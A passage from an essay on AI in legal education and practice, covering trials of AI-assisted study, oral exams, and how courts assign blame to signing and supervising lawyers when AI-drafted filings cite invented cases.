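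Testing how relying on AI affects lawyers' judgment would need a longer trial, in which some students or junior lawyers used AI for most of their research and others used it little. After a year, both groups would check drafts with planted errors, since writing a good memo and spotting mistakes in someone else's are different skills. Not all existing trials of AI in legal study make the comparison needed. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 131 students preparing for a bar exam to an ordinary chatbot, an AI tutor or a structured AI simulation. Because all three groups used AI, the trial can help people choose between tools but can't show whether students would have learned more without AI.

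Law schools can find out what their students can do unaided without waiting for such a trial. Supervised written exams that ban AI test whether a student can analyse a problem alone. Oral exams also let the examiner change a fact or ask why a case matters, so a student who has memorised an AI answer will soon struggle. Germany's state exams already include an oral part.

Oral exams have their own drawbacks. Examining 100 students for 20 minutes each takes more than 33 hours, compared with 25 hours to grade their scripts at 15 minutes each. Examiners also can't grade anonymously, so a student's gender or background may influence the grade. A school could use short oral exams for a few important courses, or have students defend a written paper. Students would still need to practice reading cases closely, because either kind of exam can reveal that a student never learned that skill without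 teaching it.

Schools and firms could reserve some assignments for learning. A junior lawyer might research and draft a motion alone, then compare it with an AI draft and explain each difference to a supervisor. Duane Morris divides work between lawyers and AI according to the assignment's purpose and risk, and would keep more human effort in work that teaches lawyers to identify issues and choose authorities. Clients may refuse to pay for the extra time. Schwarcz, who admits to some cynicism, says many firms don't care about their lawyers' long-term development. If he is right, a judge's suggestion will not change much unless clients start asking who at the firm could find a mistake.

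### Who takes the blame, and who has control?

The rule that the signer answers for everything invites the objection behind M. C. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which argues that blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on the nearest human operator, who becomes a "moral crumple zone" protecting the system and the organisations behind it. Elish draws on accidents such as the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from an autopilot.

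Lawyers seem to fit this description in one respect. They bear the consequences when a research tool invents a case, while the company that built the tool has usually made no promises to the court.

The profession replies that lawyers have the control those pilots lacked. Lawyers have more than a few minutes to correct a brief, and nobody can file it if the signing lawyer refuses. The lawyer can read every case, delete any argument or write the whole document without AI. *LNU* supports this reply. Sethi had the power to prevent the errors and chose not to use it, and the court punished him and Rounds without naming the graduates who wrote the drafts. A clear duty also gives lawyers a reason to check, which matters to clients who can't judge a brief for themselves.

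The reply is weaker when a supervisor gives a junior lawyer an AI draft at six in the evening and wants it filed by midnight. The junior formally decides whether to sign, but lacks the time and perhaps the experience to use that authority. Under Sterz and colleagues' test, someone without access to the relevant facts does not have effective oversight. Blaming only the junior would not fix the cause of the problem.

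Junior lawyers sometimes take the blame. After a motion with false citations reached the federal court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, Yen-Yi Anderson admitted she had been wrong to rely on it and fired her firm's junior attorney. The judge still punished Anderson and another lawyer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). In *Foundation Media*, by contrast, Subramanian expressed hope that nobody would punish the lawyer mainly responsible.

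Courts have also begun to hold supervisors responsible for filings that they neither wrote nor signed. In *Hill v. Workday* (N.D. Cal. 2026), an employment case, the judge wrote that lawyers can't meet their duty of candour without reading and understanding the authorities they rely on. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* reports that he fined a supervising lawyer named Webb $1,001 and ordered four hours of training, including two on supervision. He held that supervisors fail in their duty if they remain on a case and don't question defective filings.

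These decisions answer part of Elish's objection, because they move responsibility up to people who can assign more time or require a second reader. But a client who insists on a price that leaves no time for checking faces no professional discipline, and neither does the software company. Sometimes the harm falls on a client who had no control over the work. In February 2026 a New York judge entered a default judgment against a company, Affable Avenue, because its lawyer kept filing false citations, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026).

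A firm can better match blame for errors to control over the work by recording who read each authority, giving that person enough hours, and letting them refuse to approve a draft without harm to their career. If the brief in the earlier example needs 13 hours and the firm allows 6, the partner who set the budget has effectively decided that nobody will read the cases, even if a junior lawyer signs the brief.
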